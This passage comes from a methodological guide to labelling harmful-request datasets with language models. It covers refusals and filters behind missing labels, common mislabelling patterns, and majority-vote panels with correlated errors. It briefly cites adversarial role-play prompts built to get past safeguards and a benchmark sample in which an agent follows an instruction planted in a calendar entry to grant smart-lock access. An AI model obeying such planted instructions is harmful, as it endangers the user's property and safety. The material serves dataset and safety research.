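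The paper says only that these calls exhausted their retries or returned output that the program couldn't parse. The causes could include rate limits, filters, refusals or a sentence of explanation before the label. A general outage is unlikely to explain Gemini's errors, because GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next ran through the same service, Ollama Cloud, and hardly ever failed.

Gemini's and GPT-5.3-Codex's errors also seem to be related. The number of prompts that each pair of models labelled implies that both failed on 48 prompts, compared with about 32 (430 × 234 / 3,133) expected if their failures were unrelated. Something about certain prompts probably made both models more likely to fail, although a fault in the researchers' own connection could have had the same effect.

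Young and Moody report a high kappa of 0.876, but they calculated it only on the 2,488 prompts that all five models labelled. If the other 645 were harder to classify, agreement on the full set would be lower. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for missing labels, could have included most of those 645 prompts.

The paper also states that all 3,133 prompts reached three votes, but its breakdown contradicts this. In the table below, "3/4" means that four models returned a label and three of them agreed.

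| Agreement | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 2,170 |
| 4/5 | 194 |
| 3/5 | 124 |
| 4/4 or 3/4 | 547 |
| 3/3, 2/3 or 2/4 | 98 |

A prompt at 2/3 has only two votes for the winning label and a prompt at 2/4 is a tie, so neither meets the three-vote rule. The paper doesn't report how many of the 98 prompts reached 3/3, but Young and Moody's follow-up, *Code as a Weapon* (2026), counts 98 prompts in the first bank as ambiguous. The first paper still divides all 3,133 prompts into 1,618 code prompts and 1,515 knowledge prompts, and it doesn't explain how a tied prompt got its label. When five models, four of them new, labelled the 98 prompts for the follow-up, 46 came out as code and 52 as knowledge. If those labels are right, any rule that put all 98 in one category would have mislabelled about half of them.

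The follow-up covers 6,675 prompts from eight datasets and explains its missing labels much more clearly. After retries, only gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, still had missing labels. It had failed on 131 prompts at first, and another round of calls recovered eight. The other 123 kept returning HTTP 403, while harmless test messages to the same model went through. Young and Moody conclude that the company hosting the model was filtering prompts before they reached it. The filter blocked 115 of the 520 harmful_behaviors prompts (22.1%) and six of the 1,820 from CySecBench (0.33%).

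Four prompts in the follow-up ended without a majority. One passage of the paper says blocked calls played no part in this, but another says all four prompts involved a blocked call. The second passage must be right, because five votes can't split evenly between two labels and only the model with blocked calls had missing votes. All four prompts asked for a game or app that promoted harm, and the other models' votes split two to two on whether this was a request for code.

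### Harmful text in harmless tasks

A labelling prompt sets a harmless task but contains harmful text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models handle this combination. The study paired 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks, which included translation, summarising and story writing but not classification, and used OpenAI's moderation model to judge whether each reply was harmful.

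Averaged over the tasks, the share of harmful replies was 4.3% for Llama 3, 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 43.8% for Qwen3. Chu and colleagues regard these replies as safety failures, but a dataset builder needs a model that will process harmful text. The remaining replies were not all refusals, since a model can summarise a harmful text in harmless words. The translation results are a better guide to how often models refused, because a faithful translation of a harmful text is normally harmful too. Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 95.6% of the texts, so it must rarely have refused. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 61.4%, so it may have refused many. A model will probably refuse less often when labelling than when translating, because it only has to return a category name, not reproduce the text.

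The results also varied by category. On average, a text depicting graphic violence led to harmful replies on 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful text. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 7.2 for graphic violence but 0.6 for self-harm instructions. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.9 for self-harm instructions. If refusals cause even part of these differences, one model may label requests that another declines to label.

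In an experiment relevant to writing labelling prompts, Chu and colleagues asked six older models to translate 94 hateful texts, with and without a safety check first. With the check, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates were below 5%. Each model's decision to translate or refuse matched its own safety verdict more than 93% of the time.

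Asking in the labelling prompt whether a request is harmful could also make the labeller refuse. The question is still worth including, but the prompt should present harmfulness as something to record and require a label whatever the answer. It is worth running a few dozen requests with and without the question to see whether refusals increase.

### Why missing labels are rarely random

Safety training and content filters respond to a request's subject and wording, which also determine its category. A labeller that is cautious about child safety will therefore fail to return a usable label more often in that category than in fraud. Within the category, it will probably fail most often on the most explicit requests.

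Filters also differ between providers. In the moderation study by Chou and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure service blocked 255 posts sent to GPT-5 in the threat-detection test, while Google's filter blocked none sent to Gemini. The researchers counted every blocked post as a "yes", since a filter and a moderator look for similar things. This makes some sense for a yes/no question, but it credits GPT-5 with decisions that Azure's filter made. It doesn't work for sorting by category, because a block doesn't reliably show whether the problem was violence, hate or something else.

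Filters sometimes block harmless text, so a builder can't assume every blocked request is harmful. *MedAlign* (2023), a study of questions about medical records, describes Azure blocking a phrase about a baby's difficulty with breastfeeding.

Cut-off outputs can also be unevenly spread across requests, because a reasoning model may write more about a borderline request than an obvious one. Connection failures can be uneven too if the program labels one source dataset at a time and an outage falls in the middle of one. Shuffling the requests before labelling prevents this.

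In an invented example, a pool contains 5,000 requests, including 1,000 about fraud and 200 about child safety. The labeller returns no label for 20% of the child-safety requests and 2% of the rest, and the builder drops the unlabelled requests.

| True category | Requests | Unlabelled | Left | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 980 | 20.0% | 20.1% |
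| Child safety | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| All remaining categories | 3,800 | 76 (2%) | 3,724 | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| Total | 5,000 | 136 (2.7%) | 4,864 | 100% | 100% |

Child safety lost 40 requests, a fifth of its total, although the overall loss was only 2.7%. The benchmark had five fraud requests for every child-safety request before labelling, and now has about six. If the lost requests were the most explicit ones, the benchmark also tests milder child-safety requests than the category's name suggests.

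The builder would see only the log, not this table. The log shows 160 requests labelled child safety and 136 with no label. If the existing labels are right, the true number of child-safety requests could be from 160 to 296. To narrow that range, the builder has to find out what the unlabelled requests are about.

### Recovering the labels

The program should save every raw reply with its HTTP status, stop reason, model version and date. It can then give each missing label an error code that identifies the cause, because the cause determines what to try next.

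| Cause | First remedy | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Connection failure | Retry up to three times with longer waits | Run the call again later |
| Cut-off output | Retry once with a higher token limit | Use a second model |
| Parse failure | Correct the parser and reread the saved reply, then retry once | Use a second model |
| Response to the request | Retry once with the request clearly marked as data | Use a second model |
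| Labeller refusal | Retry once with a clearer statement that the task is classification | Use a second model |
| Blocked call | Retry once with the request on its own | Use another host or a second model |

Unlimited retries waste money and rarely help. With random sampling switched off, an identical prompt will usually get the same refusal, so the retry has to change something. If the instructions change, the builder should record which labels came from the new prompt. Rewording the request being labelled is a mistake because the labeller would then classify a different text.

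It is reasonable to retry a blocked call once, since filters aren't fully consistent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes sending identical prompts to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The filter let two through and later blocked ten in a row. The paper also reports that a single unacceptable paragraph could block a prompt containing 1,024 documents, and that finding the paragraphs responsible took 105 calls. A builder who sends requests in batches should therefore resend a blocked batch one request at a time, or the harmless requests in it will go unlabelled too.

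When the remedy fails, the request should go to a second model from a different developer, hosted by a different provider, which is less likely to share the first model's refusals and filters. For a filter like the one in Young and Moody's follow-up, running the same open model on another host or on the builder's own computers may be enough.

The second model may draw the boundaries between categories differently. In the example, it would label most of the 136 missing requests, including many of those about child safety, so any differences would affect that category more than fraud. To check, the builder can have it label a few hundred requests that the first model has already labelled, with extra ones from the affected categories. If their labels often differ, a person should review the second model's labels in those categories.

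People should label the requests that neither retries nor the second model can label. If retries recover 11 of the 136 requests and the second model labels 105, reviewers have 20 left to read. They should use the same taxonomy and know that the material may be disturbing. If nobody can review a request, it should keep its error code in the released dataset.

An error code should not be recorded as "Other", because it means only that the request has no label. If 150 requests in the example really belong in "Other", adding the 136 unlabelled ones would nearly double the category and suggest a gap in the taxonomy that may not exist. A builder who then discarded "Other", as STAR-1 did, would also lose the 40 child-safety requests.

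### Reporting missing labels

A dataset paper should report how many labels were missing after the first attempt, how many each remedy recovered and how many are still missing. It should also break down the initial missing labels by cause and by source dataset. In Young and Moody's follow-up, the overall rate of blocked calls for gpt-oss-120b was only 1.84%, but more than a fifth of one dataset was affected.

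The builder can calculate the rate of missing labels in each category only after the second model and the reviewers have finished. For child safety, the builder counts how many of the requests that ended up in that category the first labeller had failed on, which in the example is 40 out of 200. If the source datasets had already categorised the requests, those categories can provide an early estimate.

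The report should also give the labelling dates, because a model's refusals can change without an announcement. Dai and colleagues repeated their tests every two weeks and saw GPT-4.1 refuse far more texts about Israel in August 2025. GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September.

If some labels can't be recovered, researchers can still check whether leaving those items out changes their results. Azure's filter left 44 of the 303 questions in *MedAlign* without an answer from at least one version of GPT-4. *MedAlign* compared the models again on the other 259 questions and found similar results. A benchmark of harmful requests would need to run this check on each category separately, because the overall score could stay stable even if the score for child safety changed a lot.

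## Recognising systematic mislabelling

Wrong labels are harder to spot than missing ones because they look the same as correct labels in the log. Isolated mistakes are hard to find, but labellers tend to repeat certain mistakes, which show up as patterns in the labels. Much of the evidence comes from classifiers that only decide whether text is harmful, so it is more useful for learning what kinds of mistakes to expect than for estimating how often a labeller will confuse two categories.

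### Harmless uses of alarming words

A user thinking about starting a newsletter asked whether they could "charge people" for it. The small classifier described in *GLiGuard* labelled the question as non-violent crime. It also put a question about the worst part of family gatherings under hate and discrimination.

A classifier is likely to mislabel harmless prompts containing a word that appears mostly in harmful training examples, because it can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, many synthetic safety datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. Classifiers can largely avoid this error, at least in obvious cases. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest, a test set that includes harmless prompts with alarming words.

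General models make this mistake too. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, GPT-5 flagged violence in 11.5% of the prompts that people had judged free of it, but flagged self-harm in only 0.4% of the prompts without self-harm. The study doesn't explain the errors on prompts. For responses, it attributes 143 of GPT-5's 329 errors to alarming vocabulary in harmless text, and violence again had the most false positives. Some of the errors on prompts may have a different cause, such as hateful requests that came close to being violent.

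A harm category assigned by a model is therefore poor evidence that a request is harmful. The GLiGuard paper tested a rule that marked a prompt as unsafe whenever the model gave it any harm category. The F1 score rose from 93.4 to 97.7 on SimpleSafetyTests, where the harm is unambiguous, but fell from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation data, which has more borderline prompts.

This error shows up as a category whose requests share a word but not a purpose. To find it, a builder can list the most overrepresented words in each category and read some of the requests that contain them. Replacing the word is a quick test. If "How do I kill this process?" gets the label "violence" and "How do I stop this process?" doesn't, the word "kill" is causing the error.

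### Labelling the topic instead of the request

If a user requests an article claiming that a real bombing never happened, a labeller that sorts by topic will file the request under violence, even though the user is asking for misinformation.

Models can also confuse mentioning harmful language with using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) points out that people who argue against hateful claims, report on them or teach about them often have to repeat them. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on enforcing the rules of 95 Reddit communities. The model flagged one comment as hate speech although the writer was mocking someone else's antisemitic stereotype. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, but newer ones still struggle with context. In the GPT-5 error analysis, 155 of the 329 errors on responses involved educational,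 fictional, historical or similar framing.

GPT-5 made errors in both directions, wrongly flagging 89 harmless passages and missing harm in 63 others. Telling a labeller to ignore educational material would therefore fix some errors and cause others. It is safer to have the labeller first state what the user would receive, then choose the category from that.

Topic labelling is easiest to detect with requests that share a subject. Suppose three users send requests related to the same bombing. One asks for an article denying it happened, another for a threatening letter to a survivor, and the third for that survivor's home address. Under most taxonomies, these belong in misinformation, harassment and privacy respectively. If the labeller marks all three as violence, it is sorting by topic.

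### Choosing between overlapping categories

A request for a phishing email fits both fraud and cybercrime. If the definitions don't include a rule for such cases, the label depends on which category the labeller tends to choose.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which sorts AI security incidents by type of risk, calls this a "confusion boundary". For example, a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three of its categories: misinformation, AI used as a weapon, and attacks through images, video or audio. The category that the classifier usually picks gains incidents that could have been counted in the other two. The analysis adjusts its counts for the classifier's measured precision, but the adjustment can't correct for cases that the human reviewers also found hard to resolve.

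A fallback category can overlap with named ones too. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match platforms' terms of service to the categories of an EU database on content moderation. The database's category for other violations overlaps with the named categories because it explicitly includes nudity and adult material. The labels for scams and data protection also appeared together on 216 passages, but this is weaker evidence of a faulty taxonomy because one passage can cover both subjects.

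In a confusion matrix, overlap appears as many errors between two categories. In the invented matrix from the first section, the labeller marked 16 privacy requests as hacking but only six hacking requests as privacy, so it favours hacking. Similar numbers in both directions would suggest that the boundary between the categories is unclear. Without gold labels, a builder can look for pairs of categories where requests switch from one to the other when the order of the list changes.

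*KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a single-label Kazakh dataset, labels each prompt by its main harmful intent and adds precedence rules for common overlaps between categories. For example, sexual or other exploitation of a minor always counts as child exploitation, and self-directed harm counts as self-harm even if the prompt also mentions family conflict.

Multi-label sorting makes overlap less of a problem. In the Microsoft study, GPT-5 judged hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately, and only four of its 329 errors on responses came from overlapping categories. But those harms are easier to tell apart than fraud and cybercrime.

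### Reporting only the most salient harm

A model that is allowed to assign several labels can still assign only the one for the most obvious harm. For the SORRY-Bench request about breaking into a house and stealing passwords from a laptop, it might return only burglary. Llama Guard 3 hardly ever assigned a second category and may be an extreme case.

Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, found a likely mechanism by examining the probabilities that Llama 3 models gave to each label. The larger and fine-tuned models usually put nearly all the probability on one label at a time, even when they went on to write another. When the models sorted tweets by emotion, the label with the second-highest probability at the first step was not the one written next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The probabilities at the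 first step are therefore a poor guide to which other harms a request contains.

Increasing the number of multi-label examples among the ten in the prompt made the models return several labels much more often. Ma and colleagues didn't test harmful requests or newer models, but a builder who wants multi-label output should still include multi-label examples.

An average of barely more than one label per request is a sign that the labeller is missing labels, especially if categories that often accompany other harms are rare. If privacy seems too rare, the builder can take 100 requests labelled only as fraud and ask the labeller, for each one, whether the privacy category also applies. A person should read the requests it adds to that category, because models asked about one category at a time sometimes apply it too readily.

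### Intent hidden by fiction or indirect wording

Some requests put a harmful question inside a long story, and a labeller may call the request harmless or choose a category that fits only the story. The classifier GLiGuard missed one such request, which began as a cyberpunk novel about a programmer who finds an unknown software flaw. Its developers suggest that long narratives dilute the signs of harm, although they didn't test this. GLiGuard also missed requests that used indirect phrases and requests for persuasive misinformation that looked like ordinary writing tasks.

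The cause is partly the same reliance on wording that produces false alarms. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) studied how six models responded to requests with child-safety risks. Models that did well on openly harmful requests often did worse when the wording seemed benign, and adding a single word such as "explicit" made most of the models respond more safely. The study tested responses rather than labels, and the added word may also have changed what the request meant.

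Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, studied hidden intent by having people relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTrain. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, applied them to the rest, and selected prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were adversarial, meaning they used tricks such as role-play to get past a model's safeguards.

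Six students read the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt they wrote one sentence about what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to harmful or safe. The final dataset has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of prompts. The students relabelled 15.2% of all prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful affected 18.7% of adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others. The paper describes these two figures as shares of the prompts marked safe, but they are consistent with the overall 15.2% only if they are shares of all prompts in each group.

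The 27.5% rate can't be applied to WildGuardMix as a whole, because the sample consists of difficult cases. The main text describes them as prompts on which the classifiers were uncertain, while an appendix describes them as cases that a strong classifier got wrong. Either way, the rate for ordinary prompts is probably much lower. The classifiers were also trained on WildGuardMix's labels, so a prompt whose label conflicted with those of similar prompts was more likely to be selected.

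A changed label isn't necessarily correct. The students agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one of them had read. If harmful and safe labels were about equally common, two students would have disagreed on roughly 22% of prompts, which isn't far below the 27.5% on which the students disagreed with the original labels.

There is some evidence that the students' labels are better than the originals. Ferrao and colleagues trained the same model on the same prompts with each set of labels. Its average F1 on other datasets was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and descriptions of intent. These gains are small, but they would be surprising if the students had mostly added noise. The difference between adversarial and other prompts also fits the idea that disguises mislead automatic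 labellers, although people probably disagree more about disguised prompts too.

Descriptions of intent help show why a model makes a mistake. One classifier trained to write the intent before the label made 205 errors on WildGuard's test set. In 69% of them, it called a harmful prompt safe, often after describing the prompt's cover story as the user's real goal. On real chatbot conversations, it labelled many harmless prompts "harmful" because they contained alarming words. In a few of these cases, it described the user's harmless goal correctly but still chose "harmful".

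A labelling prompt can also ask the model to state the intent behind the request in one sentence before choosing a label. Without any training, this raised the F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.631 to 0.670. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it more, to 0.687, but a person can quickly check a single sentence of intent against the request.

Requests that hide harmful intent are most likely to be found among those labelled harmless. The builder should read the longest requests with that label and any that begin by giving the model a character to play. It is also a warning sign if a harmful category contains only blunt requests even though its sources include role-play.

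### Other languages and local slang

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran Llama Guard on 669,280 prompts that asked for misinformation in many languages. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often more than 30% to 50% in other languages. The study suggests that many prompts were missed because they don't fit the classifier's harm categories. That may explain low rates in general, but the categories were the same in every language, so the model's weakness in Igbo is a more likely cause of the gap.

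Classifiers can also label harmless requests as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that if other languages appear in training data mainly as a way to disguise attacks, a classifier may learn to treat an unfamiliar language or script as a sign of harm.

Slang causes similar problems within a language. In a separate test by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged a casual comment about someone's jean shorts because it contained a racial slur, although the human raters hadn't found the comment toxic. Test sets made by translating English prompts may miss such cases. Native speakers wrote the prompts for *KZ-SafetyPrompts* and, when a draft sounded too formal, rewrote it the way young Kazakh speakers talk.

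A builder should compare the share of requests in each category, including the fallback, across languages. A difference may be real if the requests come from different sources, so the builder can check by translating a few hundred into English and labelling both versions. A native speaker should then read the pairs whose labels differ, because a translation can lose the slang that made a request harmful.

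### When the gold label looks wrong

Some apparent labelling errors are mistakes in the gold labels. GLiGuard's developers read a selection of its errors on five benchmarks and concluded that a substantial share came from ambiguous or incorrect gold labels. In one benchmark, a request to find a hit man was marked safe. A request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional hobbit, was marked unsafe.

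Other disputed labels had more specific causes. Many of the harmful prompts that GLiGuard missed in Aegis 2.0 were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one". The annotators had seen the whole conversation, but the classifier saw only the fragment. In OpenAI's moderation data, the missed prompts that the developers examined were all personal accounts of accidents, injuries or past self-harm. Whether those count as unsafe depends on the policy.

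GLiGuard's developers benefit from blaming the labels, and they give no counts and don't describe any independent check. More importantly, they looked only at cases where the classifier and the gold label disagreed. If a gold label is wrong and the classifier makes the same mistake, the benchmark counts the answer as correct. Wrong labels can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so the analysis doesn't establish the developers' claim that GLiGuard's true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate.

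The objection doesn't make the examples wrong, though. Anyone can read the hit man request and see that "safe" is a strange label. Researchers who hadn't built the model they were testing found the same problem. Two raters working with Kumar and colleagues read GPT-3.5's 244 errors in one Reddit community and agreed with the model on 48% of its false positives and 16% of its false negatives. They too read only cases where the model and the gold label disagreed. We can reasonably conclude that wrong gold labels are common among apparent errors, but we can't estimate how many there are in GLiGuard's benchmarks.

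A fairer check would mix disagreements with cases where the labeller and the gold label agree, and hide both labels from the readers. The readers should also have the same context as the labeller. When Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the comment each post replied to, the model corrected 35% of its errors.

### Finding the cause of a disputed label

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides disagreements about safety labels into three kinds. Annotators may misunderstand or misapply the task, the policy may be unclear, or people may have different values. In one dataset, annotators were supposed to judge only a chatbot's reply, but some marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, a mistake that clearer instructions would fix. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead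 of refusing, which the policy didn't cover.

Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from many labels. For a single disputed request, a simpler test is to have two people separately apply the written definitions, without seeing the existing labels, and each name the rule that decides the case.

| Result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same label under the same rule, and the labeller chose another | Labeller error | Change the prompt or the model |
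| Both choose the labeller's label, and the gold label differs | Wrong gold label | Correct the gold label |
| They rely on different rules or can't find one that applies | Gap in the definition | Write a rule and have two new people read similar requests |
| They still disagree under the new rule, or need facts that the request doesn't contain | Real ambiguity | Accept more than one label or mark the request as ambiguous |

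The newsletter question is a labeller error under any sensible definition of crime. For the phishing email, the category definitions have a gap if one reader calls it fraud because of the deception and the other calls it cybercrime because of the method. A rule that puts all phishing under fraud would resolve the disagreement. One prompt from *Paved with True Intents* asks for a comedy sketch that only seems to be about refugees. An annotator rated it "uncertain harmful", and a longer definition of hate speech might not help, because the right rating depends on what the user plans to do with the sketch.

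Gaps in the written policy may be more common than wrong gold labels. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) audited the written policies behind tests of customer-service agents. Of the 18 problems it lists, 17 were rules that allowed more than one valid reading, and one was a gold answer that no reading allowed. Those policies covered airlines and shops, so the proportion may differ for harm categories.

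Low agreement alone doesn't prove that requests are ambiguous. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) attributes its annotators' poor agreement on satire to unclear boundaries, but also says that more training should improve agreement in general. A request therefore counts as ambiguous under the test only if a new rule has failed or necessary facts are missing.

A new rule can also hide a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying a policy often means choosing whose view of harm to adopt. If readers accept a rule only because it is written down, the dataset documentation should present it as the builder's decision. For requests that remain ambiguous, builders can follow *AgentAuditor* (2025), which evaluates records of AI agents' actions. Its experts marked unclear cases as ambiguous, and the researchers used those marks to build strict and lenient versions of the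 benchmark.

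## Using several models and resolving their disagreements

Dataset builders can have several labellers (a panel) label each request independently. When the labels conflict, either a labeller has made a mistake or the definitions allow more than one answer. Builders can therefore find doubtful labels without gold labels by looking for disagreements, but this misses mistakes that the whole panel makes.

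### Rules for combining labels

Under a majority rule, a label stands if more than half the panel chose it, as in Young and Moody's prompt bank, where three of five models had to agree. When there are many categories, three labellers can each choose a different one, so the builder also needs a rule for requests without a majority. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for classifiers that screen text, images, audio and video, used the category with the most votes and required a minimum, such as two votes out of four. That minimum still allows ties, because two categories can get two votes each. People corrected the samples with low agreement.

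A unanimity rule accepts a label only if every model on the panel assigned it. The builder then has to send the other requests to human reviewers or drop them.

In multi-label sorting, the panel can vote on each category separately. For example, three labellers could read the SORRY-Bench request about breaking into a house and stealing passwords from a laptop, then vote on whether each category applies.

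| | Property crime | Hacking | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeller B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labeller C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Voting on each label separately gives the request three labels, although no labeller gave it more than two. A vote on whole answers would have had no winner, because all three answers were different.

Voting by category can also remove every label. If A chooses only property crime, B only hacking and C only privacy, each category gets one vote out of three and the request ends up with no label. It then looks harmless, although all three labellers found it harmful. A program should flag such requests for a person to read.

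### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three labellers answer a yes/no question, such as whether a request involves fraud, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.9³ = 72.9% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 90% of the time, so the two extra labels add expense without improving accuracy.

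Real panels fall between these extremes. In a simple model, the labellers all give the same answer on a share *r* of requests, and that answer is right 90% of the time. On the rest, their errors are independent. The correlation between any two labellers' errors is then *r*, and the majority is right in 0.9*r* + 0.972(1 − *r*) of cases.

| Error correlation | Majority is right | All three agree | Unanimous labels that are wrong |
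|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 73.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 86.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

As the models' errors become more alike, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that their labels are correct. Pramanik and colleagues warn of an "agreement illusion", in which agreement is high mainly because the models all choose the fallback category.

Majority voting lowers recall in a category that each labeller usually misses. If three labellers each find 40% of privacy requests and their errors are independent, the majority finds 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%. A panel can therefore raise overall accuracy while finding fewer of the requests in its weakest categories.

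### How alike the errors are

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that answer questions about images. These models chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, against a chance rate of 26% to 27%.

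Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On 400 general pairs, the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right less often (68%) than the average model (71%).

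Some of this correlation may come from wrong gold labels. If a gold label is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. If 4% of gold labels were wrong and two models each made independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested small open models that were already wrong on more than a third of pairs. The effect would be much larger for models that are rarely wrong.

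A standard formula converts the correlation into a number of independent votes. For *k* labellers whose errors have an average correlation of *c*,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven families that judged how one sentence relates to another. At that correlation, nine models count as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would count as only 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, while equally accurate independent voters would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and half of these errors involved the same overused label, "contradiction".

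More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models had voted independently. The best single model roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on two others. Kohli's items were unusually contentious, though. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

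Adding more models doesn't help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models provided only about two effective votes on similar tasks. Changing which models were on the panel helped more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This also worked on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. However, the gain is small, and finding such replacements requires gold labels.

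None of these experiments sorted requests by harm, so the exact correlations will differ. But they all found that errors were far from independent, so a builder shouldn't rely on the 97.2% figure. It is probably worth paying for a second or third model from another company, but not for a tenth.

Some shared errors come from the instructions rather than the models. When Tai and Li repeated their codebook test with Gemma instead of Llama, using the same definitions, many errors occurred on the same documents, and "Other" was again the weakest category. If the definitions cause every model to make the same mistake, no voting rule can correct it.

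### GuardZoo: accepting unanimous labels

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a unanimity rule to build GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples for testing safety classifiers. The samples came from nine datasets, including WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, and the team merged the datasets' categories into 15. Many samples are conversations or records of AI agents' actions, so their labels can depend on more than the user's request.

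Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each marked every sample as safe or unsafe and listed the categories each unsafe sample violated. The team accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both the safety verdict and the categories. This settled 20,133 samples, or 62%.

Human annotators labelled the other 12,327, using definitions and typical examples of each category. A data company supplied 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who trained on the taxonomy and passed an exam. Mo and colleagues reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves, and randomly chosen new submissions were then checked every day.

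Of the 16,423 unsafe samples in the finished benchmark, 5,776 (35.17%) belong to two or more categories. In one, an AI agent reads a calendar entry that contains a planted instruction and tries to give someone permanent access to a smart lock. This sample is labelled as agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, and a rule allowing only one label per sample would have dropped two of these.

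The paper calls GuardZoo human-annotated, but people adjudicated only 38% of the samples. When all three models agreed on a label, it became the gold label without human adjudication, and the paper gives no error rate for these unanimous labels. If 3% were wrong, the benchmark would contain about 600 shared errors. Only 70 samples have child abuse as their sole category, so 20 shared errors there would be equal to more than a quarter of that number, but only 0.1% of the unanimous labels.

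Shared errors also favour classifiers that resemble the panel, because a classifier that repeats the three models' mistake is marked correct. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade others. Models less accurate than the grading model scored too high, especially those from the same company.

Having people review disputed labels is still a good use of their limited time, because those labels are more likely to be wrong. The builder should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous labels, since nothing else in the procedure can reveal errors that all the models share.

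### RabakBench: choosing the panel

Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested candidate labellers before choosing a panel for RabakBench, a safety benchmark in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Six experts fluent in Singlish and six models labelled the same 50 examples. The team left out one expert at a time and checked whether each model agreed with the remaining five at least as well as the missing expert had.

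Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, ahead of Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3 and Amazon's Nova Lite. The top three models answered yes or no for each of six harm categories on 1,341 examples, and the majority answer was used for each category. Their individual kappas with the human consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68.

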